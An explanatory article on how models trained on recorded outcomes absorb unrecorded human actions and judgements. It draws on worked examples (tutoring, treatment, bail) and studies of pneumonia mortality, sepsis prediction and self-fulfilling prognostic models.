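# Feedback loops in models trained on outcomes when human influences go unmeasured

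## What an outcome-trained model misses when people shape the outcome

Hospitals, lenders, schools and AI companies use statistical models built from records of outcomes, such as which patients died, which borrowers repaid, which pupils passed, or which of two answers a reviewer preferred. An outcome-trained model is one fitted to predict or bring about a recorded outcome. In most of these settings, people influenced the outcome. For example, a nurse checked on one patient more often than another, or a teacher stayed late with some pupils but not others. Records often omit this conduct, and a model fitted to them can only attribute the effects of the conduct to what was recorded.

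Y is the result, and X is the recorded inputs, such as a patient's age or a pupil's school. H is human conduct that affects the result but is missing from the inputs, such as an action, an effort, a judgement or a reaction. Y depends on both X and H, but the developers have only X and Y. A model trained on these can learn how often each result followed each set of inputs, given how people behaved while the data were collected. This behaviour is called the historical policy, though most of it is habit and nobody need have chosen it deliberately. If people kept behaving the same way, the forecasts would remain largely accurate. But organisations usually buy predictions so that they can act differently, which changes H and therefore Y.

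This produces a loop with four steps:

1. Learn: developers fit a model to past pairs of X and Y.
2. Predict: the model assigns a probability to each new case from its X.
3. Act: people see the prediction and adjust what they do, so H shifts.
4. Relearn: the new results enter the records, and developers retrain the model on them, again without H.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loop using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time. It identifies five places where a decision can feed back into the system that produced it. The most relevant here is the outcome feedback loop, in which the decision alters the result before anyone observes it. In the paper's example, a lender thinks an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes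 default more likely. Pagan and colleagues say the loop closes only if someone reuses the altered result, for instance as training data. Without that reuse, a prediction can still change the outcome it is checked against, but the error doesn't feed back into the model. The outcome loop has had little attention in the fairness literature. Of the 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions that Pagan and colleagues reviewed, they placed only one in this category.

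### The tutoring example

An invented school has 1,000 pupils in group A and 1,000 in group B. Without help, half of each group would pass the final exam. A tutor's help raises a pupil's chance of passing by 30 percentage points in either group. Last year tutors helped 80% of group A and 40% of group B, perhaps because their office was nearer to A's classrooms. Within each group they chose pupils without regard to ability, and nobody recorded whom they helped.

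| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils helped | 800 | 400 |
| Passes among them (80%) | 640 | 320 |
| Pupils not helped | 200 | 600 |
| Passes among them (50%) | 100 | 300 |
| All passes out of 1,000 | 740 | 620 |
| Pass rate the model learns | 74% | 62% |

The last row correctly shows a gap of 12 points, which is the effect of help (30 points) multiplied by the difference in how often tutors gave it (80% minus 40%). None of the gap comes from the pupils. But group is the only input, so the fitted model assigns the whole gap to group, and a head teacher who reads the output will naturally conclude that B pupils are weaker. More data would not correct this, because a million pupils under the same tutoring habits would give the same 74% and 62%, only more precisely. How the gap changes in later years depends on how the tutors respond to those two numbers.

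Statisticians have a vocabulary for what went wrong. A potential outcome is the result a case would have under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. Every pupil has two of them, the exam result with help and the exam result without. The school observes one and never the other, since a pupil can't live through the same year twice. Averaged over a group, the potential outcomes are an 80% pass rate with help and 50% without, identical for A and B. The model's 74% is neither of these. It is a blend, in the proportions that the tutors happened to use:

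P(pass) = P(pass if helped) × P(helped) + P(pass if not helped) × P(not helped)

For group A that gives 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.74. (The formula is this simple only because the tutors ignored ability when they chose.)

So 74% is the correct pass rate to predict for A pupils if the tutors carry on as before. Someone deciding where to send the tutors instead needs to know how likely a pupil is to pass with help and without it. This is a prediction under intervention, which means a prediction of the result if someone takes a stated action. In the invented school, every pupil has an 80% chance of passing with help and a 50% chance without it, so the group label should play no part in the decision.

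The usual checks on a model would not reveal the mistake. One is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 74 of every 100 pupils with a forecast of 74% go on to pass, the forecast is well calibrated, and under the old tutoring habits this one is calibrated perfectly. The other is discrimination, how well the model ranks pupils. It is commonly measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pupil who passed had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen pupil who failed, with ties counted as half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the school it is about 0.57, a modest improvement on chance. But if the tutors had helped both groups equally, the AUC for the group label would have been exactly 0.5. All of the model's apparent skill at telling pupils apart comes from how the tutors divided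 their time, and testing it on new pupils from the same year would show the same apparent skill.

### Three kinds of human influence

H has covered a good deal so far, and it helps to split it up, because the parts call for different remedies.

The simplest thing the model misses is an action taken between the prediction and the result, such as the tutor's help or the lender's interest rate. The action changes the result but is not among the model's inputs. Better records would help a lot here. If the school had logged tutoring sessions, and the tutors had chosen pupils without regard to ability, anyone could have compared helped and unhelped pupils within each group and found the 30-point difference.

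Often, though, people act on private information, which they know and use but do not record. Pagan and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, noting that human decision-makers may weigh outside information alongside the model's prediction. Suppose the tutors in group B could tell which pupils were struggling and helped them. The 400 they helped had a 30% chance of passing unaided, and the other 600 had a chance of about 63%, so the group still averages 50% without help. With help, the 400 pass 60% of the time, while the others pass about 63%. Help that adds 30 points therefore looks slightly harmful. This is confounding, a distortion that arises when something unrecorded affects both the action and the result. Logging every session would not correct it, because the log would still omit the tutor's impression of each pupil.

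The remaining influence comes from the people the prediction is about. A pupil who hears that the school gives her a 62% chance may lose heart, or may be annoyed enough to study harder. In one of the cases that Pagan and colleagues describe, members of a group with low admission rates at a college stop applying, which changes the college's next pool of applicants. They put reactions in which people respond strategically to a decision system in a separate category, which they call adversarial. Unlike the other two influences, reactions to a prediction can't appear in the first round of training data, however carefully the school keeps its records, because nobody has announced a prediction yet.

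### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists described this kind of loop decades before models were retrained on outcomes. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about a sound bank in 1932 that is ruined when a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since a forecast of the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet. He also argued that such prophecies sustain a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right all along.

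Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination, and one of his cases has the same structure as the tutoring example. White Americans who believed Black Americans were inferior withheld money from Black schooling, then cited the small number of Black graduates as proof of inferiority. Merton noted that Mississippi was spending five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil. Here race is the recorded input and graduation is the result, but the spending is left out. A second case provides a rough test. White trade unionists justified excluding Black workers from their unions by saying that Black workers broke strikes. Merton reported that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers, which is what one would expect if the exclusion had been causing it.

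In a footnote, Merton named the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. A model's prediction is likewise called self-fulfilling if people's responses to it make it more accurate, and self-defeating if they make it less accurate.

The sociologist Michael Biggs later tightened the definition. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) requires both that a belief bring about the reality it describes and that at least some of the people involved misread the order of events, thinking the belief merely reflected how things already were. In his example, a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, teaches that pupil better as a result, and then credits the good marks to the gift. The belief is self-fulfilling only if the marks would have been worse had the teacher thought the pupil mediocre. If they would have been the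 same, the teacher had judged correctly. Biggs stresses that the two cases are very hard to tell apart from the inside, because correct judgements are common too. He is also unsure that Merton's schooling case qualifies. Belief in Black inferiority may have been a rationalisation of hatred and fear, in which case a change of belief alone would not have changed school funding.

An outcome-trained model meets the condition of misreading almost by construction, because H is absent from its inputs and the pupils' group is the only available explanation for the results. Merton's other condition, that the belief be false at the start, fits less well, since 62% was the true pass rate of group B. Biggs's wording, "false or arbitrary", fits better, where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The school's two percentages are arbitrary if tutors act on them.

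Merton explained how a wrong belief comes true. In a 1978 article, the decision researchers Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth asked why experienced people fail to notice, even after seeing many results. *Behavioral Decision Theory*, their 1981 survey for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, summarises the argument. People judge a case, act on the judgement, and then use the outcome to decide how good the judgement was. But they usually don't see what happens after a negative judgement. For example, an employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Machine learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for the cases a human decision-maker let through. The outcomes people do see can also be good for reasons unconnected with the judgement. How well the accepted applicants do depends partly on the share of applicants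 who would succeed anyway, the share the employer accepts, and what the employer does for those it accepts.

Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants would do well in a job, and an employer picks ten by a method no better than drawing lots. About seven would do well without training. If the employer then trains all ten and raises the success rate to 90%, it sees nine good hires out of ten and has good reason to think it selects people well. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process and found that people can become and remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. In such settings, experience increases overconfidence because people treat each success as further evidence that their judgement is good.

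The best-known example is in the 1981 survey's section on learning and feedback. A waiter in a busy restaurant believes he can tell which customers will tip generously, and he gives them his best service. If good service raises tips, their tips will seem to confirm his belief whether or not he can judge customers. In the notation above, X is the customer's appearance, Y is the tip and H is the quality of service. The waiter at least knows whom he served well, while a model trained only on appearance and tips would have no information about the service.

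Einhorn and Hogarth point out that the waiter could test his guesses by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, then comparing the tips. This would separate the effect of his service from the accuracy of his guesses. But if his guesses were right, he would lose money on every good tipper he neglected. They thought this dilemma was quite common, and they were not confident that people who understood it would choose to learn.

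## How unrecorded human actions and choices distort the training data

The formula from the tutoring example holds for any outcome-trained model, with one adjustment. Write A for the action people took in a case, such as treating a patient or not, and Y(a) for the potential outcome under action a. The historical policy is π(a | x), the share of cases with inputs x in which people took action a. A model fitted to X and Y alone learns

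E[Y | X = x] = Σₐ π(a | x) × E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a]

where E means an average (for a yes-or-no result, a probability) and Σₐ means adding up over the possible actions. In words, the model learns the average of the potential outcomes, weighted by how often people took each action.

Human conduct enters this formula in two places. The weights π come from people's habits, which produced the whole gap in the invented school. The condition A = a brings in people's reasons, because each average covers only the cases that received the action. If a doctor chose those cases for reasons missing from X, they may differ from other cases with the same inputs. If nobody acted on such reasons, the condition makes no difference, and the formula reduces to the simple one for the tutors.

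As in the school example, more data does not help, because π is already part of the quantity on the left-hand side. Testing the model on cases that developers set aside (held-out tests) does not help either, because those cases come from the same people acting in the same way.

The blend is still the right thing to learn for forecasting alone, such as predicting how many beds a hospital will need next winter, as long as staff keep treating the same kinds of patients at the same rates and for the same reasons.

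### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die, using the records of 14,199 adults discharged from 78 hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. The models drew on up to 46 facts from the first 48 hours in hospital, such as age, a history of asthma and blood test results. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

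The models did well by the usual standards. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died, and the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers also retrained their neural network on samples of 100 to 6,000 cases and concluded that using more than about 3,000 was unlikely to improve it significantly. The held-out results therefore showed no sign of a problem, and a larger database of the same kind would not have revealed one.

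But none of the 46 inputs described treatment, and every patient in the database had been in hospital. To predict what would happen at home, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They made this assumption for practical reasons. The ideal data would have come from a trial that randomly sent patients home or to hospital, but they considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill patients would have been sent home.

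The assumption fails for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program in the project learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. In the formula, π(intensive care | asthma) was high, so the prediction for asthmatics mostly reflected how they did in intensive care. Anyone using that prediction to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics among the safest candidates, although they were at much higher risk without hospital care.

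The researchers noticed the rule because a person could read it. The neural networks were more accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each input. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, but nobody could inspect them to check. According to Caruana and colleagues, the asthma problem could have been fixed, but the team decided against using the networks on patients because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but a researcher could correct this by changing the weight.

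Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same 14,199 patients using a newer readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. It reached an AUC of 0.857, versus 0.843 for logistic regression, and again scored asthma as protective. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspected the same cause, since such patients may get care earlier and more aggressively, but left the question to further investigation.

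Their account of asthma also lacks figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care and how asthmatics fared elsewhere, so the explanation rests on medical knowledge and not on a comparison within the data. The explanation is very plausible, but the case also shows the limits of inspecting a model. An expert spots the asthma term because its sign is wrong. If good care had only halved the apparent danger of some condition, the term would still have the right sign, and probably no one would have questioned it.

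Whether the pattern is an error depends on how it is used. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana described it as "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer estimating next year's deaths among its members should keep it, as long as hospitals keep sending asthmatics to intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs a prediction of how the patient would fare with and without admission, which the database could not supply.

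### Doctors' suspicions in the data

In the pneumonia records, the care that patients received affected their outcomes but did not appear in the inputs. Often, though, clinicians' actions also affect the inputs. A blood test appears in a patient's record only because somebody ordered it, usually for a reason. For example, the pneumonia database used the same code, zero, for a normal kidney test and for one that nobody had done, and Caruana and colleagues found that a zero lowered the predicted risk. They took this to mean that doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy.

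Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, measured how much such choices reveal. They took all 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in a year and checked whether the records showed each one alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 kinds of laboratory test, they picked one test per patient at random and compared how well its result and its timing predicted survival, adjusting for age, sex and race. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind.

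Timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of 174 tests. The mere existence of an order was associated with survival in 233 of the 272. In 211 of those, patients who had the test were more likely to die, while the 22 exceptions included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups. The white blood cell count, a common marker of infection, gives the clearest picture:

| White blood cell count | Patients alive three years later |
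|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the last test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the last test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the last test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal test result at 4 am had worse survival than those with an abnormal result at 4 pm because, as Agniel and colleagues explain, doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was hospitalized explained only part of this effect.

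Agniel and colleagues object to calling these effects noise, because they contain real information about how ill a patient is. That seems right for forecasting, but the information depends on clinicians' habits of ordering tests. If a hospital began to test everybody at 4 am, the hour of a test would stop predicting anything, even though no patient's health had changed. Researchers can also mistake these habits for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to staff sampling the sicker patients more often.

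Doctors' suspicions cause a more practical problem when a model is meant to tell doctors something they have not yet noticed. Hours matter in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health-records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used tools for predicting it. The model scores each inpatient every 20 minutes from data in the electronic record. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked its scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of those stays.

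The usual test of such a model counts every score up to the moment when a patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis. Clinicians don't wait that long. In 85% of the sepsis cases, someone had already ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). Kamran and colleagues treated the first such order as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. They then took the model's highest score for each stay within three different windows, with these results:

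| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's sepsis model ranked patients no better than chance before any clinician had acted. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reported that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's input data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The inputs included antibiotics.

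Part of the drop may have occurred because less information exists early in a stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate this effect from that of clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored the orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop may have little to do with orders. The comparison is imperfect because a nursing score is also a human judgement. Taking the highest score in each window may also have lowered the AUC of Epic's model, since a patient whose record stops after a few hours has had fewer chances of a high score than one who stays for days.

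The study is also limited because it covers one medical centre, which was already using the scores to alert staff, so some of the orders may have been responses to the model. Kamran and colleagues thought the alerts made little difference, because an earlier study that excluded stays eligible for alerts had found similar performance. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients. The study and these reports could both be right, because a model that only reflects a doctor's suspicion might still help by prompting someone else to act on it. But an AUC of 0.87 is not evidence that the model detects sepsis before the doctor does.

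### When the action is on record but the reason is not

In the pneumonia case, it would have helped if hospitals had recorded every treatment and given that record to the model. But this isn't enough if the reasons for the treatments aren't recorded too, as with the tutors who could tell which pupils were struggling. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows how misleading the record can then be.

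Half the patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors can tell which is which at the bedside, but they don't write it down. Treatment raises the survival rate from 40% to 60% for severe patients and from 90% to 95% for mild ones, an average gain of 12.5 percentage points. Doctors sensibly favor the severe patients, treating 80% of them and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Not treated |
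|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 400 | 100 |
| Survivors among them | 240 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| Mild patients | 100 | 400 |
| Survivors among them | 95 (95%) | 360 (90%) |
| All survivors out of 500 | 335 | 400 |
| Survival rate in the record | 67% | 80% |

A model that includes treatment as an input learns the pattern in the bottom row, where treated patients have a survival rate 13 points lower than untreated patients. Yet treatment harmed no group. Without it, only 250 of the 500 treated patients, or 50%, would have survived, so it raised their survival rate by 17 points. Their rate was still lower because, without treatment, it would have been 30 points below that of the patients whom doctors left untreated.

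This is confounding, and it comes from the condition A = a in the formula. The 67% is the average of Y(treated) among the patients doctors chose to treat. Among all patients, it would be 77.5%. The 80% is the average of Y(untreated) among patients who mostly didn't need treatment, and among all patients it would be 65%. A hospital that believed the 67% and 80% figures and stopped treating people would see overall survival fall from 73.5% to 65%.

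The doctors' skill at identifying patients in danger causes the distortion. The better clinicians are at this, the worse their treatments can look to anyone who doesn't know why they chose those patients. If the doctors had instead treated a random half of the patients, the record would show 77.5% and 65%, and the difference would equal the true average benefit.

Recording severity would solve this particular problem, because an analyst could then compare 60% with 40% among severe patients and 95% with 90% among mild ones. In a real hospital, though, nobody can be sure that the list of reasons is complete. Test orders and their timing might stand in for some of what doctors saw, as the Boston data suggest, but analysts cannot tell from the record how much is still missing. Statisticians can adjust for recorded reasons and put bounds on the effect of unrecorded ones, but these methods depend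 on assumptions that they cannot confirm from the record alone.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

In the hospital example, the record contained a result for every patient, but sometimes the human decision also determines whether there is a result at all. This is the selective labels problem, which Einhorn and Hogarth described in hiring, where employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done. Crime records used for predictive policing have a related gap, because officers find more of the crime in places they patrol.

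Researchers have studied the problem most closely in bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge has to predict, among other things, whether the defendant would fail to return to court if released. Court records contain this outcome, Y(release), only for defendants who were released, because those in jail have no opportunity to miss a hearing.

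Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. At the hearing, 500 of them have a relative in the courtroom who will make sure they return, and 10% of this group would miss their court date if released. Among the other 500, 40% would. The file does not mention relatives. The judge releases everyone with a relative present and 100 of the rest, so 50 + 40 = 90 of the 600 released defendants miss court. A model trained on these outcomes gives every defendant with this file a 15% risk. If a court relied on that figure and released all 1,000, 250 of them, or 25%, would miss court. A held-out test would not reveal the mistake, because the held-out data also has outcomes only for defendants the judge thought safe to release.

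This matters for evaluation as much as for training. To find out whether a model would make better decisions than judges, a researcher needs to know what happens to the people it would release, but judges jailed some of those people, so what they would have done if released is unknown. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a way round this called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges.

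Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict one releases 700, of whom 126 miss court. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 900 and has the model choose the 200 it rates riskiest to jail as well, which leaves 700. The lenient judge actually released all 700, so the researcher can count how many missed court without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. If 84 did, the lenient judge's decisions plus the model's gave better results than the strict judge's at the same release rate.

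The comparison is valid only if defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, since otherwise the lenient judge may have had easier cases. A defendant's behaviour after release must also not depend on which judge granted it, and it could if one judge sets stricter conditions or sends more reminders. Even then, the comparison tests the lenient judge and the model together, because the remaining 700 were selected first by the judge and then by the model. Any private information the judge used therefore still contributes to the result.

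Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The judge a defendant sees depends largely on who is on duty, so assignment is close to random within the same court and period. State law required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, and the researchers trained their model to predict that risk. In their simulations, using the model's rankings could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

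Those two headline figures depend on estimated outcomes as well as contraction. A model that re-ranks all defendants would release some whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar files. The same kind of estimate goes wrong in the example of the relatives. The researchers checked how their results would change if jailed defendants were riskier than their files suggested, and the contraction results, which need no such estimates, also favoured the model. Judges may still have had other aims, such as keeping someone in work or protecting a victim, which a count of missed court dates would not measure.

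Contraction also leaves the training data unchanged. The model may still have learned 15% when the true figure is 25%, and the method only tests whether the model's rankings are useful among people whom a lenient judge would release. It provides no evidence about people whom even the most lenient judge would jail, and judges' private information may matter most for that group.

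## What happens when people act on the predictions

When hospital staff can see an outcome-trained model's predictions, the way they treat patients changes from the historical policy, π₀, to a new policy, π₁. The model still predicts each patient's outcome under π₀, but the actual outcomes now occur under π₁. The gap between predicted and actual outcomes depends on which patients' treatment changes and how the treatment affects them. We assume for now that developers fit the model only once, because retraining complicates the analysis.

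Staff can respond to a worrying prediction in two opposite ways. They may direct help to the people in most danger, as when doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients at high predicted risk of a heart attack. Or they may reserve help for the people likely to do well, because the help is scarce or unpleasant, or because they think it futile for the rest. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

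Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate both responses with hypothetical cases. In one, a hospital rations ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, because it uses a lot of resources and often causes complications. The hospital doesn't offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient goes without ECMO and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO improves, the hospital won't learn how much it could now help such patients, because none of them receive it. When developers later refit the model to these deaths, its prediction for such patients falls to 0%.

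The other case is a model that warns staff when a ward patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. They give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop, and the warning looks like a false alarm. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, and staff may stop trusting a tool that is helping their patients.

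In both cases the treatment works. If ECMO did nothing for transplant patients, withholding it would not change their survival. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that a high risk of death sometimes means ECMO is futile, for example in end-stage heart failure when the patient can't have a heart transplant. But the hospital is using a 9% chance of survival, which describes risk under past care, as a measure of how much ECMO would help.

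### How a harmful model can gain accuracy

The central example in van Amsterdam and colleagues is radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with better predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has taken radiotherapy away from the patients it was helping.

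Invented figures illustrate the effect on the usual measures. The centre has 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones, and used to give them all radiotherapy. Withdrawing it makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group but cuts survival from 40% to 20% in the fast-growing group.

| | Radiotherapy for everyone | Radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours only |
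|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing (of 500) | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Survivors, fast-growing (of 500) | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| All survivors (of 1,000) | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When the centre stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, a hundred more people die within six months, and the model's AUC goes up. Before the change, 60% of survivors and 40% of non-survivors had slow-growing tumours. Afterwards the shares are 75% and 33%, so tumour growth separates the two groups much better. The centre could have halved its use of radiotherapy without any extra deaths by withdrawing it from patients with slow-growing tumours instead.

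van Amsterdam and colleagues define two terms to work out when this happens. A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people use it, AUC(π₁) ≥ AUC(π₀). It is harmful to a group if that group's results are worse under the new policy than under the old one. This is a narrower sense of "self-fulfilling" than the usual one, because it concerns only how well the model ranks patients. In the radiotherapy example the ranking improves, while the 40% forecast for fast-growing tumours becomes less accurate.

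The setting is deliberately simple. The model has one yes-or-no input, which splits patients into two groups. Before deployment, the hospital treated either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, it treats only the group whose predicted probability is above some threshold, so care changes for exactly one group. The mix of patients stays the same.

Proposition 5 in the paper gives conditions for self-fulfilment. The AUC cannot fall if treatment does not lower the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, and it must fall if treatment lowers that probability in both. This is because the hospital always treats the group with the higher prediction, so a treatment that makes the outcome more likely widens the gap between the groups, and one that makes it less likely narrows the gap. If a hospital in this setting reserves a beneficial treatment for patients with a good outlook, its model's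 AUC will therefore stay the same or rise.

By Proposition 7, a deployment harms a group exactly when the hospital withdraws a treatment that was helping the group or introduces one that makes it worse off. Neither proposition depends on how well the model performed on historical data, so a high AUC in a validation study, even one at another hospital, does not guarantee that using the model will do any good.

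Together the two results produce eight cases. The third column, on whose care changes, follows from the first two.

| What the model predicts | Earlier policy | Whose care changes | AUC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; staff treat those likely to have it | Treat everyone | Poor-outlook group loses treatment | Rises | Harmful |
| | Treat everyone | Poor-outlook group loses treatment | Falls | Beneficial |
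| | Treat no one | Good-outlook group gains treatment | Rises | Beneficial |
| | Treat no one | Good-outlook group gains treatment | Falls | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; staff treat those likely to have it | Treat everyone | Low-risk group loses treatment | Rises | Beneficial |
| | Treat everyone | Low-risk group loses treatment | Falls | Harmful |
| | Treat no one | High-risk group gains treatment | Rises | Harmful |
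| | Treat no one | High-risk group gains treatment | Falls | Beneficial |

Radiotherapy is in the top row, and the sepsis warning is in the bottom row if the ward previously gave nobody early treatment. A rising AUC accompanies harm in two rows and benefit in two others, so anyone who monitors only the AUC can't tell whether patients are better off. A hospital could mistakenly keep the radiotherapy model because its AUC had improved and scrap the sepsis model because its AUC had dropped.

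The radiotherapy case may look contrived, since it relies on treatment working best for the patients with the worst outlook. van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether that matters by simulating many combinations of patients and treatments. They set the log-odds of the outcome (the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) to

β₀ + βₓx + βₜt + βₓₜxt

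where x is the patient's group, t is 1 for treatment and 0 for none, βₜ is the effect of treatment, and βₓₜ is how much that effect differs between the groups. In the main results they kept only settings in which treatment helps on average, since regulators seldom approve anything else. Harmful self-fulfilling models still turned up with moderate treatment effects, and without large differences in effect between the groups. In some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the radiotherapy figures.

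The simulation used no patient data, so it can't show how often hospitals deploy models like this. The eight-row table is also hard to apply because it assumes a constant historical policy, and hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one. In the pneumonia records, for example, asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care while others did not. Most models also have many inputs, and with many groups of patients the AUC could rise because some gained, because others lost, or both. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to later work and recommend the table only for looking back at models deployed without a proper evaluation.

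### Calibration gives a warning that refitting removes

Calibration measures the harm in the radiotherapy example better than the AUC does. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre now observes 20%. If nothing else about the patients or their care has changed, the harm is exactly that difference of 20 percentage points.

Theorem 10 in the same paper generalizes this. When a new policy treats the two groups differently, a model that was calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated if and only if, in each group, either treatment didn't change or treatment has no effect on the outcome. Calibration before deployment means that the prediction f(x) equals the old outcome rate in group x, and calibration afterwards means that f(x) equals the new rate. If both hold, the two rates are equal, so the hospital's changes didn't affect the outcome rate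 in either group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

That goes a little too far, as their own example shows. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow-growing group, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, and 500 people would have avoided the side effects. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. A policy can be worthwhile because it saves money or reduces discomfort without changing that outcome.

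Calibration gaps are also easy to misread. If the sepsis model predicts low blood pressure in 40% of some group and only 20% develop it, the gap is as large as in the radiotherapy case, but here it may be good news. A change in the kind of patients arriving at the hospital could produce either gap, even if the predictions had no effect. Gaps can also be hard to detect when the predicted chance of survival is low. If transplant patients really had a 9% chance of survival, 20 in a row would die about 15% of the time by luck alone, so a hospital that saw no survivors among 20 excluded patients would have weak grounds for suspecting its own policy.

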